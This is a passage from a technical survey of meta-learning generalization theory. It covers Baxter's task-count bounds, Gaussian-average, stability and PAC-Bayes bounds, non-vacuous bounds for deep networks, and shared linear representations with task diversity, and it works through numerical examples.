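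Learning a new task also takes many examples. By Baxter's Theorem 3, a learner that already has the features needs about 1.4 million examples to be sure that the training error of its head is within 0.1 of the true error. By the same formula, fitting the whole network to that one task would take about 66 million. Neither figure is realistic, but their ratio, about 48, is close to the ratio of the parameter counts, 1,021 to 21.

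The finite calculation at the start of this section gives an idea of how much of this is due to the method of proof. If each parameter is stored in 32 bits, there are $2^{32W}$ possible representations and $2^{32(k+1)}$ possible heads. With half of ε and half of δ allotted to each of the two conditions, the calculation requires 4.4 million tasks and 93,000 examples of each. Both numbers are about 67 times smaller than Baxter's for the same kind of guarantee, but they are still far beyond any realistic collection of tasks for a network with a thousand parameters.

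The bound still shows that some finite number of tasks is enough for every environment, as long as the capacities are finite. Doubling the size of the representation doubles the sufficient number of tasks, and halving ε slightly more than quadruples it. Later theory keeps this two-level structure but uses different tools. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) traces the field back to Baxter's covering-number bounds and lists algorithmic stability, PAC-Bayes theory and information theory among the techniques that followed.

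Baxter called the bound on the number of tasks, n, very large and expected fewer tasks to suffice in practice, because the bound covers the worst possible environment. He also had evidence from an experiment in which features with several hundred thousand parameters, learned on only 400 Japanese characters, worked for 2,600 others. He suspected that the gap comes from a specific weakness in the analysis, which is that the bound on n does not depend on the size of the head class. For the same representation network, the bound gives the same sufficient number of tasks whether each head has 20 weights or 20,000. The gap might instead reflect only the looseness of general bounds.

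## Sharper bounds from Gaussian averages and PAC-Bayes theory

Baxter's capacities count the functions needed to approximate a whole class under the worst possible distribution. Later bounds exploit the fact that a learner has data from one environment and ends up with one representation. Gaussian averages measure the size of the class on the inputs the learner received. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far the learner's final choice is from a starting point fixed in advance.

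### Gaussian averages

The random swaps in Baxter's proof give each difference in loss a random sign, and a finite cover then takes the place of the class. Another way to finish the proof is to ask how well the best function in the class can match random noise on the observed inputs. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ and inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the *Gaussian average* is

$$G(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\gamma_j\,h(x_j),$$

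where the $\gamma_j$ are independent standard normal variables and the expectation is over them alone.

A class with a single function has a Gaussian average of zero, because the noise has mean zero. A class consisting of one function with values ±1 and its negative has an average of about $0.8\sqrt N$, which is 80 for 10,000 inputs. A class that can produce every labeling of the inputs can match the sign of every $\gamma_j$, so its average is about $0.8N$, or 8,000. Such a class can fit pure noise perfectly, so a good fit to real labels is no evidence of a real pattern. Bounds use the Gaussian average divided by N, which is 0.008 for the pair of functions and 0.8 for the class of all labelings.

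Maurer and colleagues used this measure to bound transfer risk. Their learner finds the representation $\hat f$ and the n heads that together have the lowest average training error. It keeps only $\hat f$ and fits a new head to m examples of each new task. A representation has k outputs, so its Gaussian average runs over features as well as examples:

$$G(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\gamma_{ijl}\,f_l(x_{ij}).$$

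Losses lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the prediction does. L is the greatest steepness (Lipschitz constant) of any head. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

$$R_Q(\hat f)-\mathrm{er}^*_Q \;\le\; \sqrt{2\pi}\,L\,\frac{G(\mathcal{F})}{n\sqrt m} \;+\; \sqrt{2\pi}\,c_{\mathcal{G}}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2}{m}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

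Here $\mathrm{er}^*_Q$ is the lowest best-head error of any representation in the class, and $c_{\mathcal{G}}$ measures the richness of the heads in a similar way to G. For linear heads whose weight vectors have length at most B, both L and $c_{\mathcal{G}}$ are at most B.

The term with $G(\mathcal{F})$ accounts for the error from learning the representation. For many classes $G$ grows like $\sqrt{nm}$, so this term is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and extra examples per task do not reduce it. The middle term accounts for the error from fitting a head to a new task, and it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$ regardless of $n$. The last term comes from the confidence level and also shrinks with $n$.

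For a fixed set of tasks, Maurer and colleagues get a representation term of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$, instead of the $1/\sqrt n$ for new tasks. They explain the difference with an extreme environment in which every task consists of a single repeated input-output pair. The $m$ examples of a task are then identical, so a learner has only $n$ distinct observations from which to predict new tasks, however large $m$ is.

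### What the Gaussian bound gains

Unlike Baxter's theorem, this bound covers the error of a head that the learner trains. It also avoids the logarithmic factor that covering numbers introduce, so its dependence on n is $\sqrt{1/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. However, covering numbers let Baxter easily get faster rates for learners with zero training error, which Maurer and colleagues concede would be harder with their technique.

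For linear features, the representation term doesn't depend on the input dimension. If all inputs have length 1, the term is at most $\sqrt{2\pi}\,Bk/\sqrt n$, even when the input space is infinite-dimensional. But B can grow with the dimension. The projection of a unit vector onto a random direction in d dimensions has length of only about $1/\sqrt d$, so a head needs weights of length about $\sqrt d$ to produce outputs of ordinary size.

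For W = 1,000 and k = 20, Baxter's theorem required 295 million tasks with 6.2 million examples each. We can compare the new bound using a linear map from d = 50 inputs to 20 features, which also has 1,000 parameters. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit sphere, set $B=\sqrt{50}$ and δ = 0.05, and allow 0.05 for the terms in n and 0.05 for the term in m. The new bound then requires about 52 million tasks with 50,000 examples each. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, but most of the improvement is in m, the number of examples per task.

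The bound still requires a very large number of tasks, partly because the representation term grows in proportion to k. With $B$ of order $\sqrt d$, n must be large compared with $k^2d$, which is k times the number of parameters. Baxter suspected that his bound on n was too large because it ignored the size of the heads. In the new bound, the heads affect n only through their steepness L.

Maurer and colleagues also prove that sharing can beat learning tasks separately. In each of their tasks, the learner must decide on which side of a plane through the origin a point lies, and the directions perpendicular to these planes lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace. If m is well below d, any learner whose method does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes does badly on a single task. With d = 10,000 and m = 1,000, there is a 95% probability that it misclassifies at least 29% of points.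 Learning the subspace from enough tasks brings the error close to zero once m is large compared with k.

### Stability

A third approach, in Maurer's 2005 paper, looks at the algorithm instead of the class it searches. An algorithm is *uniformly β-stable* if deleting one training example never changes the loss of its output, on any data point, by more than β. Maurer applies the same idea to tasks. Let β′ bound the change in training error on any dataset when the learner loses one entire training task. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the transfer risk is at most

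$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \widehat{\mathrm{er}}_i \;+\; 2\beta' \;+\; (4n\beta'+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \;+\; 2\beta,$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_i$ is the training error on task i after the learner has adapted to it. When β′ is of order 1/n, the terms that contain it vanish as n grows, but 2β stays.

Maurer's main example is ridge regression, linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. It has β = 2/(λm), so for λ = 0.1 and m = 1,000 the last term is 0.04, while losses can reach 10. In his meta-learning version, the regression functions from earlier tasks supply features for new ones, and β′ is of order 1/n. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, but the bound applies only to algorithms that are provably stable.

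### PAC-Bayes bounds for one task

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") also lets the bound depend on the learner's output. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a *prior* π, a probability distribution over hypotheses. After training, it outputs another distribution ρ, the *posterior*, and makes each prediction with a hypothesis drawn at random from ρ. Despite the names, ρ need not come from Bayes' rule.

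The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}.$$

If π is uniform over K hypotheses and ρ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln K, which also appears in the bound for a finite class. If π and ρ are Gaussians over network weights, with variance 1 in every direction and centres a distance $a$ apart, the divergence is $a^2/2$. It is therefore small even for a network with a million weights if training moves the centre only a short distance.

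David McAllester's theorem, in the form that Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, give it, holds for all posteriors at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathrm{er}(\rho)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.07 for a divergence of zero and 0.17 for a divergence of 50, so a prior close to the eventual solution makes the guarantee much tighter. The theorem requires π to be independent of the task's own data, so the learner can't use those data to choose such a prior, but it can use data from other tasks.

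### Learning the prior from other tasks

Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, made the prior itself the thing to learn. Their learner begins with a *hyper-prior* Π, a distribution over priors. The n training tasks turn it into a *hyper-posterior* $\hat\Pi$. When a new task arrives, the learner draws a prior π from $\hat\Pi$ and uses the task's examples to turn π into a posterior. The transfer risk $R(\hat\Pi)$ is the expected loss of this procedure, and $\widehat R(\hat\Pi)$ is its average training error on the n tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every hyper-posterior,

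$$R(\hat\Pi)\le\widehat R(\hat\Pi)+\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{n\sqrt m}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\hat\Pi\,\|\,\Pi)+\frac1{n\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\hat\Pi}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\,\|\,\pi)+c.$$

The divergence between hyper-posterior and hyper-prior measures how much the learner has concluded about the environment. Its coefficient vanishes as n grows. The sum measures how far each task still has to move from the learned prior. Since the sum has n members, the factor 1/n only turns it into an average, and the coefficient of that average is $1/\sqrt m$. The remainder,

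$$c=\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big(\frac18+\ln\frac2\delta\Big)+\frac1{\sqrt m}\Big(\frac18+\frac1n\ln\frac2\delta\Big),$$

depends only on the sample sizes and the confidence level. The proof follows Baxter's two steps, from the environment to the sampled tasks and from the tasks to their data, but with divergences in place of covering numbers.

A learned prior helps when it lowers the tasks' average divergence by more than it increases the divergence from the hyper-prior. The right-hand side of the bound can be computed from training data, so a learner can choose $\hat\Pi$ by minimising it. Pentina and Lampert did this for linear predictors, learning either a typical weight vector or a common subspace. Their algorithms performed about as well as existing methods on data from 29 land-mine sites and 139 London schools.

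Amit and Meir tightened the bound. They applied McAllester's theorem to each task separately and once more to the tasks as a sample from the environment, which gives

$$R(\hat\Pi)\le\widehat R(\hat\Pi)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat\Pi\|\Pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\hat\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2nm_i}{\delta}}{2(m_i-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat\Pi\|\Pi)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}},$$

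where $m_i$ is the number of examples of task i. The divergences now stand under a square root. Suppose the tasks have an average divergence of 100 from the learned prior, with 10,000 examples each. The corresponding term in Pentina and Lampert's bound is then $100/\sqrt{10{,}000}=1$, which makes the bound useless for losses between 0 and 1. In Amit and Meir's version, with ten tasks and a negligible hyper-posterior divergence, it is about 0.08.

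Because the tasks are treated separately, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\Pi\|\Pi)$ appears in full in the term for every task, whereas Pentina and Lampert divide it by n in the part of their bound that concerns the data. This can cancel some of the gain when each task has few examples and the hyper-posterior is complex.

The difference mattered greatly when Amit and Meir trained neural networks to minimise the bounds. Their tasks were versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with either the labels or some of the pixels rearranged. Each training task had 60,000 examples and each new task 2,000. With five label-permuted training tasks, the learner that minimised the new bound misclassified 0.9% of test digits on new tasks, compared with 2.3% for a similar network trained from scratch. When the same learner minimised Pentina and Lampert's bound instead, it misclassified 83%, close to random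 guessing among ten digits, because the divergence terms far outweighed the training error in the objective. These are measured errors, and the guarantees were much weaker.

In the experiment, the learned prior depended on how the tasks differed. When the labels varied between tasks, the prior nearly fixed the lower layers of the network and left the output layer free to change. When the pixels varied, it did the reverse. In the label experiment, a prior learned from one or two tasks made new tasks harder to learn than starting from scratch did, while a prior learned from three or more made them easier.

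*Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (Farid and Majumdar, 2021) replaces PAC-Bayes with stability within tasks but keeps PAC-Bayes across them. The resulting bound is tighter when the learner adapts quickly to a new task. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert, 2024) lets the learner carry over a learned distribution over whole learning algorithms, which generalises learning a prior for a fixed algorithm.

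### Faster rates and unequal sample sizes

Square-root bounds are wasteful when training error is small. A sharper kind of bound compares the training error q with the true error p through

$$\mathrm{kl}(q|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. Suppose a theorem guarantees that this divergence is at most 0.01. If q = 0, then p is at most 0.01. If q = 0.3, p can be as high as 0.367, and the gap of 0.067 is hardly better than the 0.071 that a square-root bound would give. With zero training error the gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while at moderate training error it still shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt m$.

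For multiple tasks, such *fast-rate* bounds used to require the same number of examples in every task. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, removed this restriction. They show that the usual proof, applied to the average error over tasks, can do no better than a rate set by the smallest task. Their proof keeps the tasks apart and gives one joint inequality. Write $\hat e_i$ and $e_i$ for the training and true error on task i, and

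$$\mathcal{K}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat\Pi\|\Pi)+\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\hat\Pi}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\|\pi)$$

for the total divergence. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all hyper-posteriors and posteriors,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n m_i\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat e_i|e_i)\le\mathcal{K}+\ln\frac1\delta+\sum_{i=1}^n\ln(2\sqrt{m_i}).$$

The inequality contains n unknown true errors, $e_1,\dots,e_n$. The guarantee is the highest average of these errors that the inequality allows, found by computer search. If the number of examples for one task grows while the other tasks' samples stay small and the divergences do not change, the true error on that task still converges to its training error at the fast rate.

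The average here can be *task-centric*, which gives every task the same weight, or *sample-centric*, which gives every example the same weight. If nine tasks have 10 examples each and an error of 30%, and a tenth has 910 examples and an error of 5%, the task-centric error is 27.5% and the sample-centric error is 7.25%. Zakerinia and Lampert suggest the task-centric average for a company that wants each of its customers to be satisfied, and the sample-centric average for one that wants as few wrong predictions as possible.

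The data also determine the task-centric average less precisely, because each example from a small task carries a large weight, so a few examples can shift the result. Its effective sample size in a square-root bound is n times the harmonic mean of the $m_i$, which is about 111 in the example, although the tasks have 1,000 examples in total.

In the sample-centric case the full total $M=\sum_i m_i$ counts, and the bound has a single unknown:

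$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e^S|e^S)\le\frac{\mathcal{K}+\ln(2\sqrt M/\delta)}{M},$$

where $\hat e^S$ and $e^S$ are the sample-centric training and true errors.

Both inequalities concern the training tasks and hold for any fixed set of tasks. For new tasks, Zakerinia and Lampert assume i.i.d. tasks and apply a kl bound twice. The first application uses the training errors to bound the average true error of the n tasks. The second treats this bound as the "training error" of a sample of size n and bounds the error in the environment. When the errors at both levels are small, the gap shrinks like $1/m + 1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt m + 1/\sqrt n$.

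In an experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images split into tasks of unequal size, the benefit was larger when training error was low. The task-centric bound on the training tasks fell from 0.307 to 0.272 for CIFAR-10, which had low training error, but only from 0.595 to 0.591 for CIFAR-100, where the error was high.

### Numbers for neural networks

A bound on an error rate is *vacuous* if its value is 1 or more. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, report that earlier meta-learning bounds for deep networks were either impossible to compute or vacuous by several orders of magnitude. They obtained bounds below 1 by describing each network with very few numbers.

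All the networks start from the same random weights $\theta_0$. The learner finds k directions in weight space that all tasks share, and the weights for task i are $\theta_0$ plus a combination of these directions with k task-specific coefficients. Each shared direction is a combination of l fixed random directions, so the shared part has W = lk parameters. With n tasks, this gives k + W/n parameters per task, the same form as in Baxter's theorem.

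For 30 versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels, k = 10 and l = 65 were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. This comes to about 32 numbers per task for a network with 21,840 weights. Networks trained separately in random subspaces needed 400 numbers each.

The learner then rounds the numbers to a small set of values and compresses them. If the compressed description of all n networks takes b bits, the average true error exceeds the average training error by at most

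$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2nm}}.$$

This is close to a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior assigns probability $2^{-b}$ to a network with a b-bit description. Compressing the tasks together also helps. For 60 tasks built from the census-style tables in the Folktables data, the task-specific parts took 18.7 bits per task when compressed together and 43.2 bits when compressed separately.

The table gives the resulting upper bounds on error. The values for training tasks learned together come from the kl form of the bound. For a new task, the learner keeps the shared directions, adds a few random ones, and fits the coefficients to the new task's data.

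| Data and network | Weights | n | m | Training tasks, separately | Training tasks, together | New task, from scratch | New task, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels, convolutional | 21,840 | 30 | 2,000 | 0.612 | 0.196 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| MNIST, permuted labels, convolutional | 21,840 | 30 | 2,000 | 0.576 | 0.350 | 0.581 | 0.497 |
| Folktables, fully connected | 11,810 | 60 | 900 | 0.566 | 0.388 | 0.548 | 0.401 |
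| Products, fully connected | 13,730 | 60 | 2,000 | 0.332 | 0.203 | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 121,182 | 100 | 453 | 0.874 | 0.527 | 0.871 | 0.580 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 5,526,346 | 30 | 1,248 | 0.660 | 0.280 | 0.700 | 0.283 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 128,832 | 100 | 450 | 0.994 | 0.830 | 0.982 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 5,543,716 | 30 | 1,250 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.911 | 0.606 |

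Sharing lowers the bound in every row. But a bound below 1, though not vacuous, can still be uninformative. Folktables and Products are yes-or-no problems, where a coin toss has an error of 0.5, and the Folktables bound for separate learning is above that.

None of these values bounds the transfer risk, because those for training tasks cover only those tasks, and those for a new task apply to one task after the learner has seen its examples. A guarantee for the whole environment must also account for the small number of tasks. Suppose the average true error on 30 training tasks is 0.28, the upper bound for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10. With δ = 0.05, the environment step in Zakerinia and Lampert's theorem then gives a bound of at least 0.59, even if the divergence at that level is zero. Keeping the increase to 0.05 would take about 1,400 tasks.

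### The error that more tasks cannot remove

Most of the bounds in this section keep a term that depends only on m. In Maurer's stability bound this term is 2β, and in the PAC-Bayes bounds it comes from the average divergence of the tasks from the learned prior. Better proofs can shrink these terms but cannot always eliminate them, because the learner measures its error on the same examples it used to fit the head. In the toy environment of the first section, a majority rule with three examples per task had an expected training error of 0.24 and a transfer risk of 0.47. Any valid bound that starts from the training error must therefore add at least 0.23, however many tasks there are.

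The solution is to measure error on examples that the head has not seen. Maurer's 2005 paper does this with the *leave-one-out* error, for which the learner trains on m − 1 examples of a task, tests on the remaining one, and averages over all m ways of doing so. If the learner picks the best of K algorithms by this measure, then with probability at least 1 − δ the transfer risk of its choice, when trained on m − 1 examples, is at most

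$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\widehat{\mathrm{er}}^{\,\mathrm{loo}}_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound no longer has a separate term in m. For K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tasks, the square root is 0.05 whether each task has three examples or 3,000. In the toy environment, if the learner breaks ties at random, the leave-one-out error with three examples averages 0.48, which equals the transfer risk with two examples. The bound is now accurate, but it is still high because a learner with so few examples predicts badly.

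Splitting each task's data into a training part and a test part works similarly. Many modern meta-learning algorithms train this way, adapting to each task on a *support set* and then measuring the loss on a *query set*. *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) analysed the generalisation error of this strategy through stability.

The Gaussian-average bound of Maurer and colleagues compares the learner with the best possible head, so its m-term remains even with held-out data. In the toy environment, the best head has an error of 0.40, and a learner with three examples cannot reliably reach that error, however many earlier tasks it has seen.

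The examples of training tasks and those of a new task also play different roles, which the use of one m for both conceals. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* treats them separately, with s examples per training task and m for the new task. Its learner chooses the representation that allows the simplest heads, judged by the training task that needs the most complex one. The excess error on a new task then falls like

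$$\left(\frac{m}{\ln m}\right)^{-\beta^*+O(1/\ln^{\gamma}s)},$$

where β\* is the best exponent that any representation in the class allows and γ is a positive constant of at most 1. More data per training task therefore make the error fall faster as m grows, though the improvement is only logarithmic in s. The theorem also needs enough varied tasks and a class of representations that satisfies two technical conditions on its size, and finding concrete classes that satisfy both is still an open problem.

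## Shared linear features and the need for varied tasks

In the Gaussian-average bound of Maurer and colleagues, the error from learning the representation shrinks only with the number of tasks, however many examples each task has. This is a serious weakness because many real collections contain few tasks with a lot of data for each. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, argued that a better bound requires assumptions about how the tasks are related, beyond their being i.i.d. The most studied assumption is that all tasks use the same k linear features.

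### The shared subspace

Each input x is a vector of d numbers, and task i has a weight vector $\beta_i$ of the same length. Outputs follow

$$y=\beta_i\cdot x+\text{noise},\qquad \beta_i=B\alpha_i.$$

The matrix B, which all tasks share, has k perpendicular columns of length 1. It is the representation, which turns an input x into the k features $B^\top x$. The head $\alpha_i$ consists of k numbers. Every weight vector therefore lies in the same k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space, which the learner has to find. With d = 3 and k = 2, for example, all the weight vectors lie in one unknown plane through the origin.

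The learner cannot identify that plane from a single weight vector, even if it knows the vector exactly, because infinitely many planes contain that vector. Two non-parallel vectors determine the plane. In general, n < k weight vectors leave at least k − n directions of the subspace undetermined, while k linearly independent ones determine all of it. If k tasks have linearly independent weight vectors and many more than d examples each, the learner can estimate each vector by ordinary least squares and take the span of the estimates as its estimate of the subspace.

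Counting parameters leads to the same threshold. Specifying the subspace takes k(d − k) numbers and the heads take nk more, whereas n separate weight vectors take nd. The two totals are equal at n = k, so sharing saves parameters only when there are more than k tasks. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, found the same threshold for yes-or-no classifiers without assuming anything about the inputs.

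### Measuring task diversity

Having k independent weight vectors is not enough if they are nearly parallel. Suppose two unit vectors in a plane are 5° apart. The learner can find the plane's second direction only from their difference, which has length 0.087. An estimation error of 0.05 would barely affect predictions on either task, but it is more than half as long as this difference.

*Task diversity* measures how well the tasks cover the subspace. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices $\alpha_i\alpha_i^\top$, or equivalently

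$$\nu=\min_{u}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(u\cdot\beta_i)^2,$$

where u ranges over the unit vectors in the shared subspace. In words, take the direction that the tasks use least and average the squares of their components along it. If some direction is missing from all the tasks, ν is zero. If all weight vectors have length 1, their average squared components along k perpendicular directions add up to 1, so ν is at most 1/k, and it reaches 1/k when the tasks use all directions equally. The pair of vectors 5° apart has ν = 0.0019, compared with a maximum of 0.5.

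### Pooling the data

Write m for the number of examples per training task, as before, and m′ for the number from the new task. The learner of Du and colleagues fits B and all n heads together by least squares, keeps B, and fits a new head to the m′ examples. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and independent of the inputs.
- The inputs have mean zero and light tails. In every direction, the inputs of each training task vary at least c times as much as those of the new task.
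- The weight vectors have similar lengths, and ν is of order 1/k.
- The new task's head is random, without a strong preference for any direction.
- There are at least 2k tasks, d is at least 2k, m is well above d, m′ is well above k, and cm is at least m′.

With high probability, the expected excess error on the new task, compared with the true weight vector, is then at most of order

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk\,\ln(\kappa m)}{c\,nm}+\frac{k}{m'}\right),$$

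where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest variance of the inputs in any direction. A learner that ignores the training tasks has an error of order $\sigma^2 d/m'$. The new task therefore pays for only k numbers instead of d, and all nm training examples together pay for the dk numbers in B.

A rough calculation explains both terms of the bound. The average error of least squares is about σ² times the ratio of fitted parameters to examples. The joint fit has dk + nk parameters and nm examples, so its error on the training tasks is about $\sigma^2(dk/(nm)+k/m)$. The k/m term is at most k/m′ when each training task has at least as many examples as the new task.

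This result carries over to the new task because the training tasks are diverse. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and let E be the total squared length that k perpendicular unit vectors of the true subspace lose when projected onto the learner's estimated subspace. The training tasks' average error is at least νE, because together they use every direction by at least ν. A new task with a random head has an error of E/k on average, which is no more than the training error when ν = 1/k. An unlucky new task could have an error of E, k times as much, so the bound from Du and colleagues grows by a factor of up to k when they allow any fixed new task.

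The inputs have to vary in every direction that matters for the new task. When they do, each further example gives new information about the subspace. The extreme environment of Maurer and colleagues violates this condition because every task in it repeats a single input-output pair.

For a linear map from 50 inputs to 20 features, the Gaussian-average bound of the previous section required about 52 million tasks with 50,000 examples each. With σ² = 1, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound of Du and colleagues gives an error of 0.05 for the features and 0.05 for the new head with 40 tasks of 500 examples each and a new task of 400 examples. The two calculations use different losses, but this hardly matters when the numbers of tasks differ by a factor of about a million.

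### Efficient algorithms and matching limits

Du and colleagues assume that the learner can find the best joint fit. This is a hard optimisation problem in general, because the unknown B multiplies the unknown heads. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, avoid it with a method of moments. Their algorithm averages the matrices $y^2xx^\top$ over all training examples and takes the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An input that points along a task's weight vector tends to produce a large output, so weighting inputs by y² stretches the cloud of inputs along the shared subspace. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction and noise of variance 1, the average approaches

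$$2\Gamma+(1+\operatorname{tr}\Gamma)I,\qquad \Gamma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i\beta_i^\top.$$

If unit weight vectors are spread equally across ten directions, this matrix has an eigenvalue of 2.2 inside the subspace and 2 outside it. Pooling enough examples makes this small difference detectable.

The method does not need m to exceed d. With on the order of dk tasks, up to logarithms, a constant number of examples per task can be enough, even though that is too few to learn any of these tasks. For diverse tasks, the error on a new task is of order $dk^2/(nm)+k/m'$, again up to logarithms. Tripuraneni and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate the subspace with squared error below order $dk/(nm)$, which left a gap of a factor of k between the upper and lower bounds.

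Later methods closed this gap for balanced tasks. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning* (Ding, Du and Fang, 2026) does so with gradient descent, the kind of method practitioners use. The algorithm starts from random values, runs plain gradient descent until it is near the best fit, and then adds a regularisation term. When n is at most d, the average squared error of the n estimated weight vectors is of order $dk/(nm)$ up to logarithms. If the tasks are well balanced, the number of steps grows only logarithmically.

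For unbalanced tasks, Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, determined the exact dependence on ν. They measure the error of an estimated subspace by the sine of its largest angle to the true one. For noise of constant variance and under conditions on the sample sizes, the best possible squared sine is of order

$$\frac{d}{nm\nu}+\frac{d}{nm^2\nu^2},$$

or 1 if this is larger. Earlier upper bounds also grew with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to ν.

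Computing least-squares estimates and finding the subspace closest to them is not enough to reach this rate. If the inputs are correlated, the errors of the estimates can be correlated too, and they may tilt the subspace in the same direction for every task. In a two-dimensional example from Cai and colleagues, with an error correlation of 0.5, the estimated direction stays 22.5° away from the true one even with infinitely many tasks. Cai and colleagues remove the tilt by rescaling the estimates so that the average error is equal in all directions, finding the subspace, and then undoing the rescaling.

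### An example with one rare direction

This example uses d = 1,000, k = 10 and noise of variance 1. There are 100 training tasks with 2,000 examples each. Every weight vector has length 1 and points along one of ten perpendicular directions. All constants in the bounds are set to 1, so the results are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

In a balanced collection, ten tasks use each direction and ν = 0.1. The squared sine is then about 1,000/(100 × 2,000 × 0.1) = 0.05, and the other term is negligible. With 200 examples of a new task, fitting its head adds 10/200 = 0.05, for a total error of 0.1. Learning the new task from scratch to the same accuracy takes about 10,000 examples.

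If one direction appears in only one task, and the other 99 tasks use the remaining nine directions equally, ν falls to 0.01.

| | Balanced | One rare direction |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity ν | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $d/(nm\nu)$ at m = 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| $d/(nm^2\nu^2)$ at m = 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.025 |
| m needed for $d/(nm\nu)$ = 0.05 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

With a single task in the rare direction, ν is 1/n and $d/(nm\nu)$ is d/m, the error of learning that task alone. The other 99 tasks supply 99% of the data but contribute nothing to learning this direction. The older upper bounds, with their extra factor of 11 for the ratio of eigenvalues, would require 220,000 examples per task instead of 20,000.

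If the direction is rarer still, the learner also has trouble recognising it. The term $d/(nm^2\nu^2)$ becomes the larger of the two when ν drops below 1/m, which here means that fewer than one task in 2,000 uses the direction. The learner must then pick out one unusual task from thousands of noisy estimates.

Transfer can also do harm if the new task has plenty of data. In the balanced collection, the features contribute an error of 0.05, which more examples of the new task cannot remove while the features stay fixed. Beyond about 20,000 examples, learning the task from scratch gives a lower error. Tripuraneni and colleagues connect this with the "negative transfer" that practitioners observe. Their bounds guarantee a benefit only if the training set is more than about k/ν times as large as the new task's.

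### Diversity from random tasks

None of these theorems requires random training tasks, but tasks drawn at random from an environment can have the diversity they require. Du and colleagues note that i.i.d. Gaussian heads satisfy their condition with high probability if the variance is similar in every direction. For heads $\alpha$ of length 1, let $\nu_Q$ be the environment's diversity, defined as the smallest eigenvalue of the expected $\alpha\alpha^\top$. By the matrix Chernoff bound, n random tasks have less than half this diversity with probability at most $k\exp(-n\nu_Q/8)$. With k = 10 and $\nu_Q=0.1$, about 420 tasks are enough for 95% confidence. In a balanced environment, the number of tasks that suffices grows like k ln k and does not depend on d.

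Random sampling does not help if the environment has little diversity. If only 1% of tasks use a certain direction, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 tasks to bring this below 5%. No amount of data on the other tasks can make up for the omission. Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020) proved a general lower bound of this kind in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*. When the training tasks cover only part of the environment and the new task has few examples, the worst-case error stays above a positive level even with unlimited data on every training task.

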